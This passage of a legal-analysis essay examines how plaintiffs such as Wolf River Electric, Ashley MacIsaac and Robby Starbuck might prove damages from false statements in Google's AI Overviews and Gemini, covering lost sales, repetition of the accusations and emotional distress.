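| March 4 | $26,400 proposal | Online research showed that the attorney general was suing | The customer hadn't signed anything and might have read this on another website |
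| March 5 | $150,000 contract | Google's text described misleading savings claims, pressure and hidden fees | The customer canceled after the chief executive explained that the text was false |
| March 11 | $174,044 in solar and lighting work | There had been "several lawsuits in the last year" with the attorney general's office | The customer, a nonprofit, didn't name Google and might have heard this elsewhere |

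The total is $390,124, or $363,724 without the unsigned proposal. PPC Land reports $388,000 in canceled contracts. These figures are prices, so the lost profit would be much lower.

A fifth customer sent a salesperson a screenshot of an overview on March 5. The screenshot is strong evidence that someone read the overview, but the complaint doesn't allege that this customer left.

#### From $390,000 to $210 million

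In a letter sent to Google with the complaint in March 2025, Wolf River claimed that the defamation had cost it $24.7 million in 2024. It also claimed presumed damages on top of that financial loss. By June, it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million.

Those demands have already affected which court hears the case. Google could move the case to federal court only if more than $75,000 was at stake, and it had 30 days to do so after learning that this was true. It received the letter on March 14 but didn't move the case until June 9. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* recounts, Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled in January 2026 that the 30 days began with the letter, and he returned the case to Minnesota's courts. He didn't have to decide whether the plaintiff had lost $24.7 million. No trial or ruling on the merits has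 been reported since.

Reason notes that an amended complaint added four of the company's officers as plaintiffs because some overviews named them. This could matter for damages, since the original complaint alleges that Wolf River itself suffered "humiliation and embarrassment", which only people can feel.

### Other reasons the customers might have left

Volokh considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears to be a private figure with evidence of tangible losses. That seems right for the March 2025 customers but is much harder to say for the millions of dollars claimed for 2024.

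The search results Wolf River attached to its complaint showed average ratings from 2.2 out of 5 on Yelp to about 4 at the Better Business Bureau, and one reviewer said installers had damaged a new roof. Someone who read that review might have chosen another contractor without believing that the government had sued Wolf River. But few of these ratings rested on more than a few dozen reviews, and Wolf River had grown large despite them, so they would explain a sudden loss only if something about them had changed.

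The solar market is a more serious alternative explanation for Wolf River's losses. American homeowners installed about 31 percent less solar capacity in 2024 than in 2023, according to the industry's trade association, partly because high interest rates made loans expensive. A contractor could have lost many sales that year even without any false output about it. In February 2025, Wolf River publicly opposed two Minnesota bills that it believed would discourage people from going solar. Google could quote that statement to argue that some customers had another reason to cancel in March.

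Timing is the biggest problem for the 2024 claim. Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, so they can't have caused any of Wolf River's losses before then. The company says it discovered the false statement about a lawsuit in September, and evidence of when it first appeared would have to come from Google's records or from customers who saw it earlier. The quoted text cites the *Star Tribune* article, which Google dated November 8, 2024, so it is probably a later version than the one employees first found, unless the newspaper had updated an older article. PPC Land reports that salespeople noticed cancellations "late in 2024", which fits a loss in the final months better than a loss spread over the whole year.

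The claim over the $150,000 contract is the strongest against these objections. The customer's reported concerns matched the overview almost phrase by phrase, and neither interest rates nor roof damage would explain them. The chief executive's reassurance, which Google will cite, doesn't show that the accusation had lost its effect, because a customer has little reason to trust a company's word about itself over what looks like an independent report.

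Wolf River faces much the same hearsay problem as Starbuck. Its salespeople can generally testify to a customer's stated reason for leaving as evidence of her motive, but not as evidence of what Google displayed to her.

### Calculating lost sales

A company can claim the lost profit on each customer who named the false output, or compare its total sales with what it would normally expect. Suppose a contractor loses 25 signed contracts to cancellations in an ordinary quarter. In the quarter after a false output appears, it loses 40, and six of those customers name the output as their reason. An average contract is worth $40,000, with a profit margin of 20 percent, or $8,000.

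Documented lost profit = 6 × $40,000 × 0.20 = $48,000

Statistical estimate = (40 − 25) × $40,000 × 0.20 = $120,000

The contractor can't add the two together, because the six customers are probably among the 15 extra cancellations.

The documented figure leaves out everyone who canceled without giving the real reason. It can also be slightly too high, because 25 customers would have canceled in an ordinary quarter anyway, and one of the six may have already had doubts and used the accusation as an excuse.

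The statistical estimate includes silent customers but attributes the whole increase to the output. If cancellations varied at random around an average of 25 per quarter, about one quarter in 300 would have 40 or more. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation can't distinguish the effect of the output from that of a rise in interest rates. The estimate is also imprecise. If the normal rate is treated as known, the 95 percent range is about 4 to 29 extra cancellations, or roughly $29,000 to $236,000 in lost profit.

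A comparison with similar companies would help. If other contractors in the same area had 20 percent more cancellations that quarter, this contractor should have expected 30 cancellations, and the estimate falls to 10 × $8,000 = $80,000. The comparison could mislead if the other contractors borrowed from different lenders or sold mainly to businesses, because their cancellations might have risen for reasons that didn't apply to this one.

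Both methods miss people who read the accusation and never called. These people may be the largest group, because it is easier not to request a quote than to cancel a signed contract. The profit margin may also be wrong. Each cancellation cost more than $8,000 if the contractor still had to pay the installers it had scheduled, and less if it filled the gap the next day from a waiting list.

Courts have long accepted evidence of a general loss of business. In *Ratcliffe v. Evans* (1892), a newspaper falsely reported that an engineering firm had closed, and the English Court of Appeal let the owner prove that trade had fallen without naming the lost customers. Section 633 of the Restatement allows similar proof for injurious falsehood, a related claim over false statements that damage a business, when the plaintiff can't identify the people whose decisions caused the loss.

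The more-likely-than-not standard is also easier to satisfy here than when a plaintiff has to explain one false output. If 15 of 40 cancellations were beyond the number expected without the output, there is only a 37.5 percent chance that the output caused a randomly chosen one. But the contractor suffered all 40 losses and can claim for the 15 without identifying them. American courts usually require firmer proof that the defendant caused some loss than they do of its exact size.

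At a hypothetical profit margin of 20 percent, Wolf River's three documented cancellations would represent about $73,000 in lost profit. Losing $24.7 million in profit would take about $123.5 million in lost sales. PPC Land describes the 2024 figure as roughly $25 million in lost sales, which would mean about $5 million in lost profit at that margin. Wolf River needs its accounts to show whether the figure is lost sales or lost profit.

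### When other people repeat the accusation

Some of Wolf River's losses may have come from people who never saw an AI Overview. Its chief executive, Vladimir Marchenko, says competitors brought up the supposed lawsuit to talk potential clients out of hiring the company. On February 27, 2025, a Reddit user wrote that the attorney general was suing Wolf River over contracts with large hidden fees. A few days later, someone who had just interviewed there replied that the company had "major red flags". That exchange might more easily have deterred a job applicant than a customer.

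Under section 576 of the Restatement, the original publisher is liable for financial harm from a repetition if the person repeating the statement had a legal privilege to do so, if the original publisher authorized or intended the repetition, or if the repetition was reasonably to be expected. The third condition is the most useful to plaintiffs suing developers. The person who repeats the statement can be liable too, so the victim may be able to sue both.

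It is easy to predict that a competitor will repeat an accusation of fraud to win a sale, particularly when the accusation seems to come from Google. Google would reply that the competitor independently chose to repeat it. That reply is stronger if the competitor knew the accusation was false, since Google has less reason to expect deliberate lying than careless gossip.

In the English case *McManus v. Beckham* (2002), the singer Victoria Beckham allegedly told customers in a memorabilia shop that an autograph of her husband's was fake. Newspapers reported the story, and the shop's owners blamed the coverage for a collapse in trade. The Court of Appeal allowed them to pursue those losses, but they would have to show that she realized, or should have realized, there was a significant risk that the press would repeat her words and increase the damage.

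It is less clear whether a developer should expect a journalist to repeat a false output. OpenAI could argue that it warns users to check answers and that a reporter's job includes checking them, as Riehl did. But chatbots are now common research tools, and a developer that promotes its product for research will struggle to argue that careless copying was unforeseeable.

News coverage of the lawsuit reaches more people than most private chats, but it usually reports the accusation as false. Some readers will still remember only that Wolf River was involved in a lawsuit. Section 576 covers repetition by people privileged to report on court cases, but a court would probably hesitate to make Google pay for any resulting harm because Wolf River chose to sue.

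Models can also repeat one another's errors. By March 12, 2025, the Reddit comment was appearing in Google's ordinary results for "wolf river electric lawsuit". After that, Google's model could retrieve the comment when writing a summary and cite it as a source for the same accusation that had probably prompted the comment. Another company's chatbot could do the same. Google could reasonably have expected this, since search products routinely retrieve forum posts. To prove that it happened, a plaintiff would need the pages retrieved for each later answer.

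Google has said it "acted quickly to fix" the error about Wolf River. But according to PPC Land, a search for complaints about the company on November 11, 2025 still produced a statement that it was facing a lawsuit from the attorney general. By then, posts and news stories had repeated the accusation, and the software could have misread them. If the later statement came from one of those, the original output would have helped cause it, and the new overview would also be a new publication by Google.

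### MacIsaac's canceled concert

MacIsaac, the Canadian fiddler, alleged an unusually direct link between a false output and a loss. He said the Sipekne'katik First Nation called off his December 2025 concert after community members complained about what they had read in AI Overviews, according to National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026). The overviews suggested that he had been sentenced for sexual assault and internet luring and had spent time on a sex offender registry.

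MacIsaac has said that Google's software took the claims from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* adds that the First Nation confronted him with the summary before canceling his booking and later apologized publicly. The apology supports causation because it suggests that the organizers would have kept the booking if they had known the truth. MacIsaac's politics and behavior on stage are unlikely to explain the cancellation, because they had caused controversy for years and the First Nation had booked him anyway.

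He sued in Ontario in February 2026 for at least C$1.5 million. One concert fee could hardly account for that amount, and the claim included aggravated and punitive damages for what he called Google's "cavalier and indifferent" response. He also described being afraid when he next went on stage. Outside Quebec, Canadian law still presumes that a libel causes damage, so he could have claimed for harm to his reputation without proving that any other concerts were cancelled. He also pleaded "foreseeable republication", which would have covered the repetition of the accusation to the organizers.

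Google had removed the false statements by the time the concert made news. Powless (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that a notice of discontinuance ended the case on July 29. A discontinuance ends a suit without a ruling, so it does not show whether the claim was good. A private settlement or the cost of fighting Google could explain it.

A recent Quebec decision gives some idea of what such a claim can be worth. Quebec's Court of Appeal ordered Google to pay a businessman C$1.5 million for continuing to link to a false report that he was a convicted child molester, after he had given Google proof that the report was untrue. Howard Winkler, a Canadian defamation lawyer, told the National Post that the decision may have little influence elsewhere because it relied on provisions specific to Quebec.

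### Starbuck's emotional distress

Google argued that Starbuck hadn't explained how its outputs damaged his reputation. It wanted the Delaware court to apply the law of Tennessee, where he lives, because that state's highest court refused to presume damages in *Memphis Publishing v. Nichols* (1978). Delaware doesn't require plaintiffs to prove special damages for certain kinds of accusation.

Adams didn't have to choose between the two states' laws because she found that Starbuck had alleged enough under either. Tennessee's highest court held in *West v. Media General Convergence* (2001) that a plaintiff can rely on humiliation or emotional distress without a financial loss. Starbuck says he fears that someone will attack him or his family in revenge for crimes he didn't commit. He says the assassination of the political commentator Charlie Kirk made this fear worse. He also points to an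 arrest for threatening to kill him and an FBI investigation of other death threats.

The choice of state may matter again if he wins. *Gertz* would allow presumed damages once he had proved actual malice, and Delaware courts would award them, but Tennessee courts would still require evidence of harm.

Starbuck campaigns on divisive political subjects, and people who have never used Gemini may have threatened him for that reason. But showing that the outputs made him more afraid would be enough, even if he can't prove that they caused the threats. Such fear is believable in someone who already receives death threats and learns that strangers may think he abused children.

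Starbuck's fear also has to come from what Google told other people. Reading a false accusation alone on his own screen may have upset him badly, but that isn't publication. Gemini's figure of 2,843,917 recipients makes the source of his fear harder to prove, because the number itself would frighten almost anyone. If the software invented it, Starbuck's fear could be genuine and still come largely from an answer that only he had read.
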